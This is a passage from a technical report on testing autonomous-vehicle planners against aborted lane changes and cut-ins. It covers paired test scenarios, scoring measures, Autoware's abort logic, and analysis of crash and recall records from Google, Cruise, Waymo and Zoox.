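CrashDojo caused about as many collisions with the chosen car as SAFE-SIM, or more, while that car hit other vehicles less often and spent less time off the road. CrashDojo's tests are therefore more orderly, but these results provide little evidence about aborted lane changes because only 18 of the 200 requests were intrusions or returns, while 164 concerned speed changes along the lane. Jing and colleagues do not report collisions separately for each manoeuvre.

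They also don't measure unnecessary braking. All traffic except the ego vehicle and the chosen car follows its recorded path, so it's hard to tell whether the planner's recovery would have caused a second hazard on a real road. CrashDojo's method of describing the intrusion is still useful for a test that measures these things.

### Pairing each abort with a cut-in

Testers can pair every aborted lane change with a completed cut-in so that a planner can't pass the test by always braking or never braking. The neighbouring vehicle moves in exactly the same way in both scenarios up to a certain moment, and the planner must handle both to pass. A planner that never brakes will hit the neighbour in the completed cut-in, and one that always brakes will lose too much speed in the aborted one.

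The twins must be identical until they separate, and CrashDojo's curves don't guarantee this. Its intruding car's sideways speed falls to zero at its furthest point, while a car that is cutting in is still moving sideways there, so a predictor could tell them apart before the return begins. A test can avoid this with or without a pause. With a pause, both cars stop moving sideways at the same place, then one continues and the other goes back. Without a pause, the twins separate when one of them starts to slow its sideways movement. If that car is moving sideways at 1 m/s and decelerates at 2 m/s², it travels another 0.25 m sideways before it turns back.

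The following matrix is an illustration, not an established standard. It uses the lane and car widths of the running example and assumes a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s² when the neighbour stops its sideways movement and turns back. The gap and closing speed are the values when the neighbour starts to move sideways. The last column gives the deceleration the ego vehicle needs in the completed cut-in if it holds its speed until the completed and aborted twins diverge.

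| Test | Neighbour's side at its furthest in the abort | Lateral speed out / back | Pause | Gap | Closing speed | Twins separate after | Deceleration then needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m short of the line | 0.5 / 0.5 m/s | none | 30 m | 5 m/s | 1.2 s | 0.5 m/s² |
| B | 0.3 m over | 1.0 / 1.0 m/s | none | 30 m | 10 m/s | 0.9 s | 2.4 m/s² |
| C | 0.3 m over | 1.0 / 1.0 m/s | 2 s | 50 m | 10 m/s | 3.4 s | 3.1 m/s² |
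| D | 0.75 m over | 0.8 / 0.8 m/s | 2.6 s | 35 m | 5 m/s | 4.8 s | 1.1 m/s² |
| E | 1.1 m over | 1.5 / 1.5 m/s | none | 30 m | 10 m/s | 0.9 s | 2.4 m/s² |
| F | 1.1 m over | 1.0 / 0.5 m/s | 1 s | 30 m | 10 m/s | 3.2 s | too late |

Test A checks for overreaction to a drift that stays inside the neighbour's lane. Test D copies the average pause in the Californian recordings, with the neighbour's centre 0.15 m short of the marking. In test F, the neighbour blocks the ego vehicle's path for so long that, without braking, the ego vehicle would hit it after 3.0 seconds, before the two versions of the test diverge. The ego vehicle therefore has to brake in both versions. If it starts braking one second into the drift, it has to decelerate at about 2.1 m/s² for the abort and 2.5 m/s² for the cut-in. Without such a test, a planner could learn that an aborted lane change never requires braking.

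A full test would vary these values, since a planner could otherwise be tuned to six known cases. Three values for each of the six settings would give 729 pairs. More values would soon give too many pairs to run, so the tester may have to run a sample. At least some of the tests should leave the neighbour's original lane open beside the ego vehicle, to see whether the planner steers into it. They also need a following car that can brake.

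Testers can use the pairs to check the test itself. Until the two manoeuvres diverge, the planner receives the same information in both runs and should behave the same way. If it consistently brakes earlier for the real cut-in, the simulator is probably exposing information that no sensor could measure, such as a lane-change flag. Autoware's behaviour can vary between identical runs, so testers would need to repeat each pair before drawing that conclusion.

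Because each pair contains one abort and one cut-in, the results show how well a planner adapts but not how cautious it should be. Firm early braking is sensible if 95 of 100 such movements on a real road end in a cut-in, but excessive if only five do. Testers can't weight the two results properly until someone measures how often drivers abort a lane change.

### Scoring the pairs

Five measurements cover the failures described above:

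- **Peak deceleration** is the hardest braking in the run.
- **Speed lost** is the ego vehicle's starting speed minus its lowest speed.
- **Recovery time** runs from the moment the twins separate until the ego vehicle is back within 0.5 m/s of its starting speed. It applies only to the aborted lane change.
- **Plan reversals** are the number of times the ego vehicle brakes again after releasing the brake, or reverses a sideways movement it has begun.
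- **Minimum distance** is the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other vehicle, including the one behind.

The table applies some of these to three simple planners in test B. Two of the planners brake, both starting 0.4 seconds after the neighbour begins to move. One brakes at 3 m/s² until it matches the neighbour's speed, whatever the neighbour does. The other brakes at 1 m/s² until half a second after the twins separate, then either brakes at 3 m/s² or speeds up again. Both accelerate at 1 m/s² to regain speed, and their brakes respond instantly.

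| Planner | Abort: peak deceleration | Abort: speed lost | Abort: recovery time | Cut-in: minimum distance to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s | 0 s | collision at 10 m/s |
| Always brakes | 3 m/s² | 10 m/s | 12.3 s | 9.3 m |
| Brakes gently, then decides | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s | 1.0 s | 3.0 m |

Averaging the two runs would hide these differences, because the planner that always brakes could make up for a poor result in the aborted lane change with a large distance in the cut-in. Each run needs its own pass mark, and the mark for the aborted lane change should allow for unavoidable braking. A tester can use the neighbour's whole path to work out the gentlest braking that would have kept the vehicles apart, then penalise only braking harder than that. In test F, a planner should not lose points for about the first 2.1 m/s² of braking.

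Plan reversals matter most in tests C and D. A planner that brakes as the neighbour approaches the line, releases the brakes during the pause and brakes again when the neighbour continues has one reversal. It may still avoid a collision, so the mistake could go unnoticed if only the minimum distance is measured.

### When the ego vehicle turns back

The ego vehicle may also have to abort its own lane change, for example because a car in the new lane speeds up. *Performance of Driver-Vehicle in Aborted Lane Change Maneuvers* (Lee, 1996) calculates whether an experienced human driver, warned a given time after starting a lane change, could still avoid a crash by turning back. The result depends on the car's speed, the closing speed and the gaps along and across the lane. *Motion planning for autonomous lane change manoeuvre with abort ability* (Chandru and Selvaraj, 2016) presents a planner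 that can turn back, and tests it in simulation against unexpected behaviour by other vehicles.

If Autoware finds partway through a lane change that its path has become unsafe, its response depends on how far the manoeuvre has progressed, according to Autoware Foundation's description of the lane-change module:

1. If the ego vehicle is still preparing and has not left the centre of its lane, it cancels the lane change and carries on as before.
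2. If it has started to move over, it follows a new path back to its original lane.
3. If it can no longer return, it continues the lane change, and other modules decide whether to slow down or stop.

Autoware checks the vehicle's outline at its present position and a short time ahead on its current course. The vehicle can return to its original lane only if neither outline extends past the lane boundary by more than a set tolerance. In the idealised 7.6-second lane change, the side of the car reaches the line after 2.7 seconds. If, for illustration, the look-ahead is one second and the tolerance is zero, Autoware could turn back only during the first 1.7 seconds. The rule avoids abrupt steering, but it doesn't compare the danger of returning with the danger of continuing.

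Autoware's developers also had to keep the planner from alternating between two plans, so the module counts unsafe results and considers returning to the original lane only when the count passes a threshold. This prevents the vehicle from reacting to a single bad measurement, but it delays a necessary return. If the module checked ten times a second and waited for five unsafe results, a vehicle moving sideways at 1 m/s would travel another half a metre. The foundation acknowledges that, for safety reasons, it has done little real-world testing of the return manoeuvre, and that the current limit on how abruptly the vehicle may steer back is arbitrary.

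At every step, the planner in *Safety-driven Interactive Planning for Neural Network-based Lane Changing* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) checks whether proceeding with the lane change would leave the car a safe way back to its original lane. If not, the car holds its lateral position, or returns if holding is also unsafe. The check assumes that the car ahead in the new lane brakes hard while the car behind accelerates at up to 4 m/s². If the driver behind appears willing to make room, the planner assumes that the car behind will slow down instead.

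| Simulated traffic | Planner | Lane changes completed | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest setting | Conventional MPC | 92.6% | 7.4% |
| | Neural network alone | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| | Neural network with a safe way back | 80.3% | 0% |
| Hardest setting | Conventional MPC | 71.8% | 28.2% |
| | Neural network alone | 74.3% | 25.7% |
| | Neural network with a safe way back | 38.8% | 0% |

Every attempt by the two comparison planners ended in a completed lane change or a collision. The new planner avoided all collisions but left 61% of lane changes unfinished in the hardest setting. Its safety guarantee holds only if it judges the driver behind correctly or always assumes the worst. Liu and colleagues also treat the original lane as a safe place to return to. On a busy road, another car may have filled the space behind the vehicle ahead, and turning back would then cause the second hazard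 that the abort was meant to avoid.

**When completing is safer.** Suppose the original lane is still free and a faster car is approaching in the new lane. If the ego vehicle turns back, it has to leave that car's path before the car arrives. If it completes the lane change, the other driver has to slow down. With the figures in Regulation 157, that driver takes 0.4 seconds to respond and should not have to brake harder than 3 m/s². For a closing speed *v* and a return that takes *t* seconds to clear the other car's path, the distances needed are:

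- to return: vt
- to complete: 0.4v + v²/6

Completing the lane change needs less distance than aborting it when *v* is below 6(t − 0.4). The table is calculated for an ego vehicle that is still moving sideways at 1 m/s and can accelerate back toward its original lane at 2 m/s².

| Ego vehicle's overlap with the other car's path | Time to clear it by returning | Completing needs less distance if the closing speed is below |
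|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 1.2 s | 4.6 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.4 s | 5.8 m/s |
| 1.3 m | 1.7 s | 8.1 m/s |

The further the ego vehicle has moved over, the more often completing the lane change is the better choice, but a very fast car in the target lane can still make turning back safer late in the manoeuvre. There is therefore no single point of no return. The calculation depends on the other driver braking if the ego vehicle continues, and on the original space still being free if it returns.

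Testers can also use paired runs here. In one run, the driver behind makes room after the ego vehicle has begun to move over, and in the other that driver speeds up. Foretellix's "regret" and "hugger" patterns could help classify what the ego vehicle did. However, the three-second limit for "hugger" could also catch ordinary lane changes, since drivers in the NGSIM analysis occupied two lanes for an average of 4.0 seconds during a completed lane change. A test should therefore measure how long the vehicle stops moving sideways as well as how long it straddles the line.

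## Checking the tests against crashes and recalls

Crash records can reveal gaps in a test programme. For each recorded crash, a tester notes how the other vehicle moved, works out which part of the driving system went wrong, and looks for a test that would reproduce the error. If there isn't one, the programme needs a new test. A type of cut-in that never appears in crash records may still be dangerous, because the records leave out near-misses.

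### What the public records contain

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the public files list the company, vehicle, month, road type, object struck and a short narrative. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the narrative and the software version confidential. For *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of several hundred crashes. Nearly all had some text blacked out, and a few were blacked out entirely.

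None of the fields records the predictor's forecast. A typical narrative describes the ego vehicle slowing and another vehicle making contact. The wording would be much the same whether the sensors missed the other vehicle, the predictor misjudged it or the planner reacted too slowly.

Recall filings contain more information about causes. A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must describe the defect, the events that led to its discovery and the remedy. But companies write these filings themselves and often describe the remedy only as a software update.

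California has also required companies that test automated vehicles to report *disengagements*, in which a test driver takes over or the system hands back control. These reports briefly describe the reason for the disengagement but don't include the vehicle's forecast of surrounding traffic. If the driver takes over early, nobody sees what the vehicle would have done.

Crashes that follow a takeover can be especially informative. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's own coding of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The table combines its rear-end crashes and same-direction sideswipes.

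| Control at impact | Crashes | Automated vehicle struck the other one |
|---|---|---|
| System, no safety driver | 504 | 14 (3%) |
| System, with a safety driver | 186 | 1 (under 1%) |
| Safety driver, after deliberately switching the system off | 45 | 14 (31%) |

Safety drivers probably took over in some of these 45 crashes because they saw a collision coming, although a takeover can also cause one. Excluding these crashes because a human was driving at impact would remove nearly all the cases in which a supervised vehicle hit someone else.

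### Four crashes with a wrong forecast

**Google and a city bus, 2016.** A Google test car had stopped in a wide lane in Mountain View, California, because of sandbags around a storm drain. When the light turned green, the car let a few vehicles pass and then moved back towards the centre of the lane, according to the company's accident report, quoted by Live Science. A bus was approaching from behind. The car predicted that the bus would yield, according to CBS News, and the car's left front struck the side of the bus at 2 mph (3 km/h). The bus was travelling at 15 mph (24 km/h). Shepardson (2016), in *Google Self-Driving Car Hits Bus in California Crash*, reports that the test driver also expected the bus to slow, and that they made contact three seconds later.

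The system must have detected the bus in order to predict that it would yield, so the error was in the prediction. The planner then relied on that prediction for too long, since a car at 2 mph can stop within about 15 cm and could have corrected the mistake almost until contact. Google blamed a recent software change, according to an article republished by Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group. In its monthly report for February 2016, Google said its cars would now be less likely to predict that buses and other large vehicles would yield. In this crash the ego vehicle, not a neighbour, was moving sideways, and it wrongly predicted that the driver behind would make room.

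**Cruise and an articulated bus, 2023.** In March 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco that had pulled out of a stop in front of it. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus turned into the lane. The predictor treated the hidden front as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, but the bus was slowing down. Cruise wrote afterwards that the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h).

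The sensors had lost sight of the bus's front section, but the rear section, which the car was about to hit, was in full view. The software gave more weight to its forecast for the hidden part than to the measured movement of the visible part, so the planner braked late. Cruise updated the software in all 300 vehicles two days later but didn't explain in its filing what changed. Of the four crashes, this one is the closest to a cut-in, but the predictor misjudged the bus's speed after it entered the lane, not its sideways movement.

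In Phoenix in 2023, a truck was towing a pickup backwards and at an angle. The truck was in the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane beside it. A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either crash.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the problem to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. It doesn't mention a detection failure or describe the planned path. The predictor probably based the pickup's expected motion on the direction it was pointing, which was misleading throughout the tow. The second collision shows that the error was repeatable and not the result of one bad measurement. Because the pickup was partly in the lane throughout, this was a related lateral prediction error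 rather than a cut-in. Waymo updated all 444 vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

**Zoox and a car that stopped, 2025.** In April 2025 an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox hit a car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a defect in which a vehicle creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops, but the system makes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle will keep going. According to Carrier Management (2025), the robotaxi slowed and steered right, apparently to pass behind the other car. When that car stopped, the robotaxi braked hard but couldn't avoid it.

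The predictor was overconfident, and the planner relied on a single prediction, steering into space that the other car was predicted to leave. Zoox doesn't report a sensing fault. It found that the problem arose only above 40 mph (64 km/h), which may be because a late correction needs more room at higher speed. Braking at 7.6 m/s², a car needs 21 m to stop from 40 mph but only 8 m from 25 mph. Zoox released new software to all 270 vehicles within nine days of the crash but didn't describe the change in its filing. The other car was leaving a driveway rather than changing lanes, but the planner faced the same problem as in an aborted lane change.

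### Would existing tests have caught them?

| Crash | Cut-in? | What a test needs to reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Google and the bus | No, the ego vehicle moves over | A vehicle behind that looks able to yield but doesn't |
| Cruise and the bus | Yes, at low speed | A long vehicle that enters the lane, hides its own front section and then brakes |
| Waymo and the pickup | No | A vehicle that travels at a constant angle to its heading and straddles the line |
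| Zoox and the stopping car | No, but similar to an aborted lane change | A vehicle that creeps forward and stops, with tempting space behind it |

The Mcity cut-in test would probably have missed all four errors, because its neighbouring vehicles were ordinary cars that always completed the lane change at a steady speed. Adding parameters such as braking on entry and early stops would help, but the test would also need new kinds of vehicle to cover the bendy bus and the towed pickup.

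The four cases can't show how common each error is. They are on record because a collision happened and the company explained the forecast. In each case, the company fixed the software before the public knew enough to build a test, so outsiders can't check whether the fix works in similar situations.

### Crashes that the planner could hardly have prevented

Many sideways conflicts in the records would make poor planner tests. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reproduces Waymo's reports to NHTSA. *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes how, in Atlanta in September 2026, a Waymo car had stopped for a red light in a left-turn lane when another car moved into that lane and hit it from behind. The register also reports that in Scottsdale in June, an SUV travelling at high speed crossed two lanes and hit the rear corner of another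 Waymo car waiting at a red light, seriously injuring the SUV's driver.

In a third report, from Las Vegas in July, a Waymo car was slowing for a stop sign with its right indicator on when an SUV moved right and struck the car's rear corner, according to The Machine Record. This crash is harder to judge than the first two because the report doesn't give the car's deceleration, so a reader can't tell whether its braking surprised the driver behind.

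NHTSA's data show that such cases are common. Wiacek counts 303 same-direction sideswipes and similar angled crashes among light vehicles, and the other vehicle struck the automated one in 94% of them. In the crashes without a safety driver, the automated vehicle was stopped in 43%, picking up a passenger in 24%, parked in 10% and driving straight ahead in only 18%. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, quotes two reports from the same category in which a passenger opened a door into a passing car.

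Even counting vehicles with safety drivers, fewer than 60 sideswipes in four years involved an automated vehicle driving straight ahead with its system on. These are the most worth checking for a missed cut-in. A tester who treated all 303 crashes as planner failures would spend most of their time on crashes involving stationary cars.

### Crash rates by type

Waymo publishes the largest set of crash rates, covering 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas, but only on surface streets. Teoh and colleagues made a separate comparison for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. They read each crash narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

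| Crash type | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waymo's figures, injury crashes** | | | |
| Lateral | 0.25 | 0.04 | −82% (−91% to −69%) |
| Front-to-rear | 0.62 | 0.32 | −48% (−58% to −36%) |
| **Teoh and colleagues, police-reportable crashes** | | | |
| Sideswipe, either direction | 0.77 | 0.18 | −77% (−88% to −55%) |
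| Hit from behind | 0.43 | 0.26 | −40% (−65% to +3%) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 0.43 | 0.04 | −91% (−98% to −63%) |

Waymo doesn't publish intervals for individual crash types. The two in the table are calculated from its counts, assuming the human crash rate is exact. Waymo had 12 lateral injury crashes, compared with 68 expected for human drivers, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

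The low lateral rate alone doesn't show that Waymo's cars predict cut-ins well, because analysts record a collision caused by late braking, such as Cruise's, as a front-to-rear crash. The last row of the table is more relevant to late braking and is also favourable to Waymo, but it is based on only two crashes.

Waymo chose the human benchmark and the adjustments to it, and one adjustment affects the front-to-rear result much more than the lateral one. It allows for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without it, the lateral reduction would still be about 74%, but the front-to-rear reduction would fall from 48% to about 23%. Waymo's count of crashes in which an airbag went off doesn't use this adjustment and shows 87% fewer lateral crashes and 41% fewer front-to-rear ones.

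Waymo lets other researchers download its data, and its researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Teoh and colleagues' results agree with Waymo's, which is reassuring because they adjusted for unreported crashes differently. But their study also relies on Waymo's mileage and crash narratives, so it isn't fully independent. Other companies publish little or no mileage, so outsiders can't calculate comparable rates for them.

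The comparison has two further limits. About half of the Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a vehicle can do better than that average without meeting the regulators' careful-driver standard.

### Unnecessary braking

Another recall provides the clearest case of unnecessary braking for a road user alongside. According to Zoox, one of its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it in Las Vegas in April 2024, and a motorcycle hit it from behind. A second motorcycle collision followed four days later in San Francisco. NHTSA opened an investigation that May and closed it in April 2025, after Zoox had recalled the software. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* also describes the danger of unnecessary braking when another road user is following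 closely.

Wiacek's data measure the role of sudden braking across the whole fleet only indirectly. Of the driverless vehicles hit from behind by another vehicle, 78% were stopped, 13% were moving at a lower constant speed and 9% were slowing down. This suggests that sudden braking isn't the usual cause, but a vehicle that had just braked to a halt for no reason would count as stopped.

Being hit from behind is also the only crash type in the table whose confidence interval is consistent with no improvement over human drivers. Careless drivers behind could explain this, and so could some unnecessary braking by the automated vehicle. The crash reports can't separate the two, because they don't record whether the neighbouring vehicle that prompted the braking ever entered the lane. They also omit cases where the driver behind brakes in time to avoid a crash.

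### Freeways

Published crash rates are least informative about the roads where high-speed cut-ins happen. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them, and Teoh and colleagues also excluded them. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in their study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less.

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 involved road closures rather than neighbouring vehicles. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in June, Waymo reported that its cars might enter construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause is a planning error that also matters for cut-ins, since a planner that swerves away from a neighbouring vehicle may steer into a worse hazard.

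In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after three cars drove into closed construction zones and another tried to pass a police car that was holding back traffic. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes the recalls that followed. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem. These incidents and recalls don't show how well Waymo's cars handle a neighbouring vehicle that drifts towards them at 30 m/s.

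### The missing near-misses

Crashes are too rare to show quickly whether a new predictor is better. Waymo had one lateral injury crash per 23 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, the next 23 million miles would average two such crashes instead of one, a difference chance could easily explain. Near-misses and hard braking happen far more often, and the vehicle's logs record the forecast, the braking and what the neighbouring vehicle did. NHTSA's crash reporting rules don't require companies to publish any of this.

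Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage by month and location, use standard codes for damage, and state who or what was driving immediately before impact. These changes would make crash rates easier to calculate, but to reveal prediction errors, companies would also have to report the probability that the predictor gave to the other vehicle's actual path, for example one, two and three seconds before each crash or hard stop. Testers could then tell whether the forecast was late or the vehicle responded late to a good forecast. They could also count how often a vehicle braked for a neighbouring vehicle that stayed in its own lane.
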